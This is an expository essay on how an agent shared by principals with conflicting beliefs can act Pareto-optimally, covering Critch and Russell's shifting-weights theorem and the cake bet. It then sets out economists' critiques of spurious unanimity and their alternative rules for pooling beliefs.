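A robot that acts many times faces a harder problem, because the best action now depends on what it will do later. All three papers address this by combining the two principals' outlooks into one new POMDP. A principal's outlook is the POMDP that contains that principal's prior and utility function.

The new problem begins with a weighted coin toss that selects Alice with probability w₁ or Bob with probability w₂. The starting state, the effects of actions and the sensor readings then all follow the selected person's probabilities, and the payoff is that person's utility. The coin is tossed only once, and the agent never sees the result.

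A policy's expected payoff in this problem is w₁ times Alice's expected utility plus w₂ times Bob's, the sum that Pareto-optimal policies maximise. So a policy is Pareto optimal for Alice and Bob if and only if it is optimal for the coin problem under some choice of weights. Critch and Russell call this the Mixture Lemma. It reduces the problem of serving two principals to that of a single decision-maker with one set of probabilities and one utility function. Desai and colleagues point out that the construction generalises a standard device in Bayesian reinforcement learning.

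With the coin, each principal's utilities are weighted by that principal's own probabilities. Dai's merged AI, which left the safe shut, averaged the priors and the utilities separately, so it judged the first AI's prospects partly by the second AI's beliefs. With equal weights in the coin problem, trying the first AI's guess on that AI's behalf is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.35. The best other use of the first AI's dollar is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the agent tries the guess. The same calculation favours trying the second AI's guess on the second AI's behalf.

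### The recursion

When there is a single decision-maker, a policy is optimal if and only if, at every history that can occur, its action is the best one available given how the policy will act afterwards. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and it allows us to work backwards from the last step. At a history h, the expected payoff of an action in the coin problem is

P(Alice's side | h) · E₁[U₁ | h, action] + P(Bob's side | h) · E₂[U₂ | h, action].

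Bayes' rule supplies the two probabilities. Let P₁(o | a) be the probability that Alice's prior gives to the observations so far, given the actions that the agent has taken, and let P₂(o | a) be the same for Bob. Then

P(Alice's side | h) = w₁P₁(o | a) / [w₁P₁(o | a) + w₂P₂(o | a)].

Bob's formula has the same denominator, with w₂P₂(o | a) above it. The denominator doesn't depend on the action that the agent is about to choose, so it cannot affect which action is best. Dropping it leaves the main theorem of the three papers. At each history, the agent chooses the action, or the probability distribution over actions, that maximises

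w₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁[U₁ | h, action] + w₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂[U₂ | h, action].

With more than two principals, the sum has one such term for each. Each term is the principal's conditional expected utility multiplied by a shifting weight, which is the principal's initial weight times the probability that principal gave to the observations, given the actions. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it follows this rule for some set of initial weights.

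To update the weights, the agent only needs to keep one number for each principal and multiply it by the probability that the principal gave to each new observation. If Alice gave a sensor reading a probability of 60% and Bob gave it 30%, her weight doubles relative to his. Only the ratio of their probabilities matters, so Alice also gains weight relative to Bob from a reading she gave a probability of 1% if he gave it 0.1%.

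The formula takes the actions as given so that a principal gains only by predicting how the world will respond, not by predicting what the agent will do. If both principals gave the observations so far a probability of zero, the formula is zero for every action and the agent may do anything.

### When the weights stay fixed

If Alice and Bob share all their beliefs, P₁(o | a) and P₂(o | a) are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's form with its fixed weights.

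The theorem departs from Harsanyi's form in two ways. The principals' weights can change with the observations, and the robot judges each principal's outcomes by that principal's own beliefs. Agreement about the observations removes only the first difference. Suppose that Alice and Bob expect the same sensor readings, but Alice thinks watering will save the roses, Bob thinks it will drown them, and the robot will never see the result. Their weights stay fixed, but the robot still has to use Alice's beliefs to judge what watering would do for Alice, and Bob's beliefs to judge what it would do for Bob.

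Each principal's utility can depend in any way on the whole sequence of states, so the theorem also covers principals who discount the future at different rates. If their beliefs also differ, the weight on each principal's remaining rewards changes with both the agent's observations and the discounting schedule.

Critch (2017) and Desai and colleagues use the weak form of Pareto optimality, and the theorem is correct as stated for that form. For the strong form, which Critch and Russell use, a weight of zero causes the same problem for the theorem as for their lemma. Suppose that all the weight is on Alice and that she is certain the cake is red. The rule then permits the robot to throw a green cake away, because Alice gives that case no probability and Bob has no weight. If the robot gave the green cake to Bob instead, his expected utility would rise from 0 to 27, and Alice's, by her own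 prior, would stay the same.

### The cake bet

The robot has three ways to divide the cake and two colours to respond to, so it has nine deterministic policies. Critch focuses on the policy that gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy. Both prefer it to an even split, which would give each of them 20.

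Five of the nine policies are Pareto optimal:

| If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects | Best when Alice's initial weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 | below 1/19 |
| Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 | between 1/19 and 2/11 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 | between 2/11 and 9/11 |
| All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 | between 9/11 and 18/19 |
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 | above 18/19 |

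The frontier consists of these five points and the straight lines joining neighbouring ones. The unconditional split, at (20, 20), was the corner of the frontier when the owners agreed about the colour, but now it lies well inside. The worst policy is the reverse bet, which gives a red cake to Bob and a green one to Alice. Each owner expects only 3 from it.

The ranges in the last column follow from the recursion. Alice gets the whole cake whenever her current weight is more than twice Bob's, as in the original example. If her initial weight is w, the ratio of her weight to Bob's after a red cake is 0.9w to 0.1(1 − w), so she gets all of it if 9w > 2(1 − w), or w > 2/11. Similarly, Bob gets all of a green cake if w < 9/11. The bet is therefore optimal for any initial weight between about 0.18 and 0.82, whereas the split was optimal only between 1/3 and 2/3 when the owners shared their beliefs.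 Owners who cannot agree on exact weights may still agree on the bet.

Disagreement about the colour also means that a small concession by one person can greatly benefit the other. A policy that always favours Bob gives Alice an expected utility of 0 and Bob 30. If Bob lets the robot split the cake when it is red, which he considers unlikely, he gives up 1 unit of expected utility and Alice gains 18.

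The weights can shift without changing what the robot does. Suppose that half a cake is worth h to each owner and that the initial weights are equal. After a red cake, giving everything to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting scores 0.9h + 0.1h = h. The robot carries out the bet if h is below 27, which is also when each owner prefers the bet to a guaranteed split. If h were 28, the robot would still weight Alice nine to one after a red cake, but it would split the cake.

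### Why a fixed weight on conditional expectations fails

Critch and Russell prove that a robot cannot produce the bet if it keeps the weights fixed and updates only the expectations, and that every such robot is worse than the bet for at least one owner. The robot would look at the cake, work out each owner's conditional expected utility for every way of dividing it, and maximise r times Alice's plus (1 − r) times Bob's, with the same r for both colours.

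For every value of r, at least one owner expects less than 27. Neither owner cares about the colour, so the objective ranks the three divisions the same way for a red cake as for a green one. If r is below 1/3, Bob always gets the cake and Alice expects 0. If r is exactly 1/3, giving the cake to Bob ties with splitting it. The robot may break the tie differently for different colours, but Alice never gets more than half a cake, so she expects at most 20. If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake, and both owners expect 20. If r is 2/3 or more, the first two cases apply with the owners' roles reversed.

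Ties need separate treatment because they let colour influence the robot's choice even when the weights are fixed. At r = 1/3, a robot that splits a red cake and gives Bob a green one reaches (18, 29), which is on the true frontier. But the opposite rule, which yields (2, 21), scores equally well on the robot's objective. If half a cake were worth exactly 15, all three divisions would tie at r = 1/2, and a robot with fixed weights could carry out the full bet through tie-breaking alone. With half a cake worth 20, the split beats both of the other divisions whenever those two tie, so tie-breaking cannot produce the full bet.

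The result does not rule out every use of fixed weights. If Alice and Bob chose an entire policy in advance by maximising w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] with equal weights, they would choose the bet. The proof rules out a robot that applies the same weights again after seeing the cake. It also rules out a robot that evaluates w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ using any single set of probabilities of its own, because the colour would not change that robot's ranking either.

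### Bets between the principals

Critch and Russell compare the agent to someone who holds the stakes in a bet. Alice and Bob might bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, even though neither would base any important decision on the answer. The person holding the stakes now needs the answer to know whom to pay. The colour of the cake matters to the robot for the same reason.

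In Critch's example, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Alice therefore asks for more priority if they appear and offers Bob more priority if they don't. By the theorem, if the two start with equal weights, Alice's share of the total weight rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%, if the Horsemen appear, and falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%, if they don't. By their own probabilities, Alice and Bob each expect to end up with about 75% of the weight on average. Both can welcome the arrangement because their expected shares add up to more than 100%. If the policy could settle a further bet that both of them wanted, it would not yet be Pareto optimal.

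A betting pool would produce the same shares. Each principal starts with 50 points and spreads them over the possible observations in proportion to his or her own probabilities. Alice puts 45 points on the Horsemen appearing and 5 on their staying away, while Bob puts 10 and 40. If the Horsemen appear, Alice and Bob divide all 100 points in proportion to their stakes on that result, so Alice receives 45/55 of the pool, or about 82%. Betting in proportion to one's probabilities follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of a gambler's wealth.

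It is less obvious why anyone would want to bet influence over an agent by that rule. Losing a little money always leaves a bettor worse off, but losing a little weight usually leaves the agent's action unchanged. At a threshold such as 2/11, however, a tiny change in weight determines who gets the cake. A selfish principal who could choose each bet separately would consider only the thresholds. The formula doesn't depend on them because the principals choose a whole policy, not a series of separate bets. The shifting weights describe the policies that remain once the principals have made every change that benefits them both, and changes in weight that never affect an action harm neither of them.

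Altruists also have a reason to accept these bets, even though a bet only moves things from one person to another. Suppose Alice wants Bob to do well by his own estimate, and he wants the same for her. Both will then favour any policy change that raises both their expected utilities, and replacing the split with the bet raises each from 20 to 27. On this argument, altruists who disagree about the facts should trade influence for the common good.

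The argument depends on whose forecast an altruist uses for another person's welfare. By her own beliefs, Alice expects the bet to bring her 27 and Bob only 3, a total of 30, while splitting the cake is sure to bring a total of 40. If she wants to maximize the total, she will reject the bet, and so will Bob, by the same reasoning. The bet produces a total of 30 whatever the colour turns out to be, because one of them gets the whole cake and the other gets none. It therefore appeals to altruists only if each judges the other's prospects by a forecast they think is wrong.

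### The coin as a link between fact and value

Critch also considers taking the hidden coin more literally. After a red cake, a robot with equal initial weights assigns 90% probability to Alice's side. On that side, the world follows Alice's probabilities and her utility is the correct one to pursue, so the robot treats the cake's colour as evidence about what ought to happen. Neither owner reasons this way, because seeing the cake changes their beliefs but not their utilities. Critch accepts that the coin is a fiction that links "is" and "ought", and that people often regard mixing the two as an error.

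Critch suggests that the fiction might still describe something in human experience. Many people feel that moral questions have right answers and that observing the world can reveal them. If someone acts approximately on a mixture of several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, new evidence will shift them towards the values of the outlook whose beliefs predicted it. Critch thinks this shift could feel to that person like discovering the answer to a moral question. This is speculation about psychology, and the theorem does not depend on it.

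The coin also helps with computation, because the coin problem is an ordinary POMDP that existing planning algorithms can solve. Desai and colleagues used one to guide an agent across a small grid on behalf of two principals. The conference referees, whose reports are in NeurIPS's *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), considered the work novel, but one objected to the words "reinforcement learning" because the agent calculates its actions from models it receives in advance and does not learn by trial and error. The referee would have called the work sequential decision-making under uncertainty. Unlike the other objective functions for shared agents discussed so far, this one was published with a planning method rather than a training method.

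### Sharing an agent instead of racing

Critch wanted to make joint ownership of AI systems more attractive, because principals who find no joint policy appealing will obtain separate systems. A household could end up with two robots working against each other, and Critch and Russell warn that two nations could enter an arms race in militarised AI, in which neither has enough time to make its own system safe. Critch adds that debating whose values a jointly owned system ought to serve is pointless if the parties never build it.

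A party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA, is the outcome it can expect if talks fail. In the interview with Filan, Critch said he values Pareto optimality mainly because it makes a joint plan more likely to beat both sides' alternatives. Suppose that Alice and Bob could each buy a smaller cake, worth 22. Neither would agree to a guaranteed split of the large cake, which is worth 20, but both would agree to the bet, which is worth 27. Even if a mediator doesn't know what the alternatives are worth, improving the plan for one owner without making it worse for the other can only raise the chance that both will accept.

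A Pareto-optimal policy can serve Alice alone, in which case Bob would have no reason to accept it. Or suppose that acting alone is worth 27.5 to Bob and 22 to Alice. Bob will reject the bet, and Alice will reject the policy that gives her 18 and him 29. Both would accept a fair lottery between the two, which is worth 22.5 to Alice and 28 to Bob. But at an initial weight of 2/11, every lottery between those two policies satisfies the recursion, including ones that Alice or Bob would reject. Critch lists this as the first of six problems to solve before his result can support real negotiations.

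The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Critch's result in *New paper*, which connects it to disagreements among AI developers. A developer who thinks it will be very difficult to align a powerful AI with human aims already has a strong reason to avoid a race. The benefits of cooperation are less evident to those who think it will be easier. MIRI hoped that formal methods could produce policies that each party prefers both to a simple compromise and to racing. For example, two developers might both expect to do well out of an agreement that their joint system will give more priority to the cautious one's goals if early tests go badly, and to the other's goals if they go well.

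Critch and Russell also have more ordinary products in mind, such as office software that a team controls, household robots that a family owns, and a security system that several companies or countries share. They think the same idea could improve contracts. Parties who disagree about the future already tend to make implicit bets in their contracts, and stating these bets openly might lead to terms that both sides like better, provided they keep to the contract after the bets are settled.

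The theorem supports only part of this case. It identifies the joint policies that cannot be made better for one side without making them worse for the other, but the three papers do not model the choice between sharing and racing. Differences in belief can also make racing look better. If two nations each think they have a 90% chance of winning a race for the whole cake, each values the race at 27 before its costs, which is as much as the bet offers. Shifting weights would then lead the nations to share only if both took the costs and dangers of racing seriously.

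People may also turn down a Pareto-optimal policy because it seems unfair. A second NeurIPS referee, who found the paper "conceptually genius", doubted that human principals would insist on Pareto optimality in this setting, since people often prefer a fairer arrangement to an efficient one that favours the other side. By 2020, Critch was presenting the result as descriptive, not normative, and in part as a negative result. He told Filan that he did not think agents should be run this way, because the dynamics the theorem describes can lead to bad outcomes. He saw a trade-off between cooperation and fairness, because the bet makes people more willing to cooperate but then penalises those who joined with mistaken beliefs.

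Critch used the interview itself as an example. Suppose he had agreed to record it with software he assumed was safe, while Filan knew that the company behind it had no respect for privacy. Critch's false belief would have led him to accept a plan that later hurt him. Filan replied that stock markets also reward people who know more, and that most people seem to tolerate them. Critch rejected this defence, pointing to the Occupy Wall Street protests and saying that markets give a lot of resources to institutions that are good at prediction and leave out people who have no such institution behind them. He worried that someone might simply apply the formula to principals who had all been enthusiastic at the start, some of them because they were wrong about what would happen.

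Critch did not propose a rule to replace it, though he thought fairness should constrain any such rule, including Harsanyi's. He also pointed to a difference between preferences and beliefs that the papers do not use. An agent's designers should try not to change people's preferences, but principals can share information and correct one another's beliefs, and he hoped researchers would design ways for them to do so.

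## The case against honouring agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

Critch worried about principals who like a joint plan only because some of them are wrong about what will happen. Alice and Bob, for example, both prefer the cake bet to splitting the cake, but only because each is confident of winning. Economists have debated this problem since at least the 1970s. Several argue that such agreement gives nobody else a reason to carry out the plan, and that the Pareto principle should apply only to agreement with a better basis. Their argument grew out of theorems about groups whose members have different beliefs.

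### The impossibility theorems

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published one such theorem in 1979, and Philippe Mongin published another in 1995. Both lead to dictatorship when beliefs differ, as Nakamura (2026) notes in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) states Mongin's result informally. Suppose that all members of a group maximise expected utility by their own probabilities, as in Savage's theory. The group must do the same with one probability distribution and one utility function, while respecting the Pareto principle ex ante. If the principle covers only cases in which everyone strictly prefers one option, the group has to adopt some member's probabilities or some member's utility function. If it also covers shared indifference, and cases in which an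 option is better for one member and worse for none, no group preference meets the conditions.

To see where the conflict comes from, suppose the robot can also hand out a plum, which only Alice likes, and a biscuit, which only Bob likes. Alice thinks the cake is red with 90% probability, so she is indifferent between getting a plum if the cake is red and getting one if a roulette wheel stops on a segment that covers 90% of the wheel. Bob doesn't care about plums, so he is indifferent too, and by the Pareto principle so is the group. If the group places any value on Alice's plum, its own probability for red must be 90%. Bob thinks the cake is red with 10% probability, so the same argument with his biscuit and a 10% segment makes the group's probability 10%. The group can avoid the contradiction only by placing no value on one of the treats, which means ignoring the person who likes it.

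The size of the disagreement makes no difference to this argument, since 50% and 51% conflict just as 10% and 90% do. Vaguer beliefs help a little. In a 2016 theorem by Eric Danan and colleagues, each person has a set of plausible probabilities and ranks one option above another only if every probability in the set supports the ranking. The group can then give weight to everyone if the sets overlap. If Alice's range for red is 50% to 90% and Bob's is 10% to 60%, the group can use the range from 50% to 60%. Most of this benefit disappears if people can find some probabilities more plausible than others, as Nakamura allows. The group can then give weight to everyone only if some distribution is most plausible to all of them. If Alice's most plausible figure is 56% and Bob's is 55%, the group has to ignore one of them, however much their ranges overlap.

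Critch and Russell's agent respects the Pareto principle ex ante without ignoring anybody, so it must give up the other condition. It judges Alice's plum by her probability for red and Bob's biscuit by his, and it never needs a probability of its own. With equal initial weights, its objective in the cake example could be that of someone who thinks red and green equally likely but cares nine times as much about Alice as about Bob if the cake is red, and the reverse if it is green. Savage's theory rules out such a preference because it requires an outcome to have the same value in every state of the world. The hidden coin makes the agent look like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser only by adding an imaginary fact about whose side is the real one. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, points to earlier economic work that also found such state-dependent group preferences compatible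 with the full Pareto principle.

The theorems do not settle which condition to drop. According to Mongin, most writers would keep group rationality and drop the Pareto principle. He wanted an argument against the principle that did not assume a particular theory of group rationality.

### Spurious unanimity

Baccelli and Pivato's obituary *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)* (2020) credits Mongin with the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement on an option that arises only because differences in belief and in value cancel out. Mongin argues that an observer who ranks options on behalf of a group needs reasons for the ranking. People's preference for an option is not in itself a reason, since they may have overlooked its consequences or be expressing a mere taste. The observer can, however, adopt people's own reasons, which under uncertainty are their probabilities and utilities. If those reasons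 conflict, the observer has to decide whose are right before endorsing anything, and the Pareto principle gives no guidance on that.

Mongin illustrates this with a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a neighbour that is modernising fast. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to end their old way of life, and want it to. The rest expect it only to make life a little more convenient, and want the old way of life to survive. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if everyone agrees, and everyone does. Mongin argues that the organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to build the bridge, though other reasons might justify it.

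In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel in which one will die. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to losing, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. The duel is therefore worth at least 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 to each of them, so both prefer to fight. But if they agreed on the probability p that the first man wins, the duel would be worth 6p − 5 to him and 1 − 6p to the other. These values add up to −4 whatever p is, so at least one of them is negative, and that man would back out.

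The cake bet has the same structure. If red has any single probability p, Alice expects 30p from the bet and Bob expects 30(1 − p). A guaranteed split is worth 20 to each of them, so the bet matches it for Alice only if p is at least 2/3 and for Bob only if p is at most 1/3. No probability satisfies both, and their expected total falls from 40 to 30 whatever p is. The bet looks like a gain to both owners only because they disagree about the colour.

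People with identical beliefs can also reach a spurious agreement if those beliefs are imprecise. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) describe two politicians, Ann and Bob, considering a reform that would give Ann 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other, and Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. Both consider any probability between 20% and 80% plausible for either state. The reform is worth 10 to Ann if the state that favours her has an 80% probability, and 10 to Bob if the state that favours him does, so neither judges the status quo to be at least as good as the reform.

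In their other paper, Kurata and Nakamura required a group to share every reservation of this kind, and under risk the requirement fitted well with weighted sums. Here the requirement would stop the group from ranking the status quo at least as high as the reform, even though the reform gives the two politicians an average of −20 in both states. They prove that under this kind of uncertainty, the requirement usually forces the group to ignore somebody's tastes.

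Mongin extends his argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the first effect enough to put up with the second, and the reverse is true of the other group. Mongin thinks their agreement is still spurious. This is harder to accept, because nobody has made a mistake and both groups will get what they expected. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) distinguish the two cases. They accept trade based on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong, but point out that when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken.

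### Pooling beliefs

One way to exclude agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs is to apply the Pareto principle only where beliefs agree. Gilboa and colleagues call an option a lottery if all members of the group assign the same probability to each of its possible outcomes. Their condition requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. They prove that this condition holds if and only if the group's utility function is a linear combination of the members' utility functions and the group's probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities. Further conditions make the weights positive.

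The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again. The result for probabilities is more surprising, because the condition applies only to events on which people already agree. Suppose Alice and Bob both give an event a probability of 50%. Each is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if the event doesn't happen. The group must be indifferent too, so its probability is also 50%. Now suppose every member considered two other events equally likely but the group did not. Combining half of the first event with half of the second event's complement would produce an event to which every member gives 50% and the group does not, which the condition rules out. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the members' probabilities for it, and combining events in the same way shows that the dependence is linear. The argument assumes that events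 can be divided as finely as one likes.

With equal weights on beliefs, the robot gives a red cake a probability of 50%, values the bet at 15 for each owner and splits the cake. It would split the cake at any other pooled probability too, because neither owner cares about the colour. The weights on beliefs are separate from those on utilities, which is useful if one principal knows more than the other. A household could give Alice's forecast most of the weight when the robot predicts the weather and still give Bob's wishes equal weight when it decides what to do on Saturday.

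Dai's merged AI also averaged beliefs and utilities separately, and its two founders rejected it because it would have left the safe shut. Such pooling rules violate the ex ante Pareto principle in cases like this, and some of their supporters consider that an advantage. Gilboa and colleagues cite the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who noticed in 1968 that every expert on a panel may prefer one option even though another has higher expected utility when their probabilities and utilities are averaged. Raiffa thought the second option was the better choice.

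Averaging people's probabilities can give the wrong answer even when they all report the same one. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back without showing the other. Suppose that one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. An observer asks each person how likely it is that the two of them drew an even number of white balls in total. Someone who drew a white ball answers 10%, because the total is even only if the other person drew one too. Someone who drew a black ball answers 90%. If both answer 10%, the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even, but any average of the two answers is 10%.

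The problem disappears once the two people hear each other's answers, because each can then make the same inference. Critch and Russell assume that their principals have already reached this stage, so the urn is an objection only to pooling the beliefs of principals who have not. In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) treat such cases, which they call complementary ignorance, as an objection to the restricted condition.

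They also object to deriving the group's beliefs and values from the same theorem, because what a group should believe depends on evidence, while how much each person's interests should count is an ethical question. They propose a separate condition for each. The condition for values relies on events to which people with very different beliefs still assign nearly the same probability. Alice and Bob may disagree about how much rain will fall on Saturday, but both will put the chance that the eighth decimal digit of the amount is odd very close to 50%. Applying the Pareto principle only to options that depend on finer and finer details of this kind yields a weighted sum of utilities but does not determine the group's beliefs. The robot's owners could then agree on the weights and take the forecast from a weather service.

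The condition for beliefs covers only options with two possible outcomes, and only when everyone ranks those outcomes the same way. If each person has a single probability distribution, the condition makes the group's distribution a weighted average of theirs and does not constrain values.

Kurata and Nakamura similarly preserve their requirement about reservations by limiting it to options over which tastes agree. Suppose the reform would now give both politicians 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so that it is worthwhile only if the first state has a probability of at least 70%. Ann thinks this probability is between 60% and 80%, and Bob thinks it is between 20% and 30%, so neither will call the reform at least as good as the status quo. Under an earlier rule by Danan and colleagues, the group could keep 80% as its only probability and adopt the reform. Kurata and Nakamura's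 condition pairs each of Ann's probabilities with each of Bob's and requires the group to keep some weighted average of each pair. Pairing Ann's 60% with Bob's 30% gives an average below 70%, so the group won't call the reform at least as good as the status quo either.

### Testing a trade against shared beliefs

Another approach tests each proposed change separately, without assigning beliefs to the group. The no-betting Pareto criterion, which Gilboa and colleagues proposed in 2014, requires everyone affected to prefer the change by their own beliefs. It also requires that there be a single probability distribution, which nobody has to believe, under which all of them would be at least as well off with the change as without it.

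The switch from a split to the cake bet fails the second part, since no value of p gives both owners 20. A trade between people who disagree can still pass. Suppose Alice puts the chance of red at 60% and Bob at 40%, and the robot is already set to carry out the bet. Each owner expects 18 from the bet, so both would rather switch to a split. A shared belief of 50% also supports the switch, because it raises each of them from 15 to 20. The trade works as insurance, and their disagreement reduces each owner's expected gain from 5 to 2.

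In slides from 2012, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong give an example of a trade that is purely a bet. Joe is 90% sure that a pillow has a natural filling, and Bob is 90% sure that it is artificial. The loser will pay the winner $100. To find out, they have to cut the pillow open and split the $50 cost of a new one. Each expects to gain 90 − 10 − 25 = $55, but together they are certain to lose $50.

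The shared belief that lets a bet pass the no-betting test can be far-fetched. *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu 2017) changes the pillow example to allow three possible fillings. Alice and Bob both know there is a 10% chance that the pillow contains valuable goose down, in which case they will sell it and make $30 each. Otherwise, Alice wins the bet if the filling is polyester, and Bob wins if it is feathers. The loser pays the winner $10 and also covers the pillow's full $90 price. Alice gives polyester an 80% chance and Bob gives feathers 80%, so each expects to gain $1. They would also both want the bet if they shared the belief that the chances were 70% for goose down, 20% for feathers and 10% for polyester, so it passes the test. Qu would allow only shared beliefs that keep the probabilities people already agree on. If goose down stays at 10%, any shared belief gives Alice and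 Bob a combined expected loss of $75, so they can't both expect to gain and the bet fails.

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) proposes belief-neutral efficiency, a test of allocations under a range of shared beliefs. An allocation is belief-neutral efficient if it is efficient under every weighted average of the participants' beliefs, and belief-neutral inefficient if it is inefficient under every one. In the cake example, the averages run from a 10% to a 90% chance of red. At 50%, both owners would do better with a split than with the bet. At 90%, a robot that ignored the colour could keep Alice at 27 and raise Bob from 3 to 6. At every other probability in the range, some policy also beats the bet, so the bet is belief-neutral inefficient. The split is efficient at every probability in the range, so it is belief-neutral efficient.

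This verdict is stronger than the no-betting criterion's. Under that criterion the bet is not an improvement on the split, but the split is not an improvement on the bet either, because neither owner prefers the split. Of the five deterministic policies on Critch's frontier, which are Pareto optimal by the owners' own beliefs, only the full bet fails belief-neutral efficiency. Giving Alice all of a red cake and splitting a green one passes, because the result lies on the straight edge between those two divisions whatever the probability of red. In other problems belief-neutral efficiency may give no verdict, because a policy can be efficient under some of the averages and inefficient under others.

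Both criteria depend on what counts as a belief. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting definition may be too narrow for people without precise probabilities.

### What changes after an observation

Critch's objection to his own result was that the agent penalises people for having been wrong. Pooling rules differ in how far they avoid this, and Dietrich shows why with a more elaborate duel. The first man is stronger with probability 0.85 by his own estimate, the second man is stronger with probability 0.05, and the second man has a better weapon with probability 0.10. The second man's figures are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The first man has the same utilities as before, while the second gives 1 to winning and 0 to both dying and not fighting. Then both learn that neither of them has a better weapon. The table gives the value of the duel, compared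 with 0 for calling it off:

| Judged by | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Second man | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Average utilities, linear average of current beliefs | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Average utilities, linear average of original beliefs updated by Bayes' rule | −0.75 | 0.08 |
| Average utilities, geometric average of beliefs | −0.74 | 0.01 |

The third and fourth rows start with the same pooled belief but end up on opposite sides of zero. A group that takes a new linear average after every piece of news therefore departs from Bayes' rule. Dietrich points out that such a group cannot carry out stable plans, and that someone could offer it a series of bets that guarantees it a loss.

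A geometric average avoids the discrepancy. For each state, the group raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results together, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Bayes' rule divides all of a member's remaining probabilities by the same number, which the rescaling cancels out, so the group gets the same result whether it updates or pools first. Dietrich proves that if there are at least three states, only one kind of rule has this property, responds continuously to members' preferences and satisfies a very weak Pareto condition, which applies only when everyone has the same beliefs about everything. The rule averages utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically, with weights that may depend on people's values but not on their beliefs.

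Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, doubts that pooling opinions before updating should always give the same result as pooling them afterwards. Suppose Alice gives a 90% chance to no disease outbreak and 10% to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When news arrives that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who sees only these new opinions, and has no other reason to favour either expert, would treat the two possibilities as equally likely. But someone who knows the original forecasts should trust Alice less, because she gave the news a probability of only 10%. Yang would require the order not to matter only when the experts already agreed on the probability of every state that the news excludes. Together with a standard axiom of Savage's, this weaker requirement leads to linear averages. The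 full requirement, combined with Yang's two conditions on respecting the experts' unanimity, always makes one expert a dictator. Dietrich avoids that result because his Pareto condition is weaker.

The comparison with Critch and Russell's agent becomes clearer if we write out what happens when a group updates a linear average by Bayes' rule. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the original weights on beliefs and P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to the observation o, the group's new belief is

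[λ₁P₁(o) · P₁(· | o) + λ₂P₂(o) · P₂(· | o)] / [λ₁P₁(o) + λ₂P₂(o)].

Each person's weight is multiplied by the probability that he or she gave to the observation, exactly as in the theorem about shifting weights. In Yang's example, Alice's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/11. Here, however, the weights apply only to beliefs. An accurate principal's forecasts come to count for more, but that principal's wishes count no more than before. The rules compare as follows:

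| Rule | Weights on beliefs | Weights on values | Group follows Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell's shifting weights | Follow accuracy | Follow accuracy | Yes, in the problem with the hidden coin |
| Linear average of the priors, then updated | Follow accuracy | Fixed | Yes |
| Fresh linear average after each observation | Fixed | Fixed | Not in general |
| Dietrich's rule | Fixed | Fixed | Yes |

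The second rule largely resolves Critch's objection. A principal who predicts badly loses influence over what the robot expects, but the robot serves that principal as much as before. Principals who are confident in their own forecasts will still see this rule as a worse deal than the bet.

### The charge of paternalism

Alice and Bob can object to all these alternatives on the grounds that the robot is theirs. They have heard each other's reasons, each knows that one of them must be wrong about the cake, and they still want the bet. A designer who gives them a robot that splits the cake is protecting them from an informed choice. The economists who propose narrower criteria are aware of this problem. Brunnermeier and colleagues warn in their slides that "One cannot liberally overturn revealed beliefs." Qu accepts some benevolent paternalism, but fears that criteria as strict as belief-neutral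 efficiency would block too many trades and reduce economic activity. Most of these tests also require someone to find out what people believe and want.

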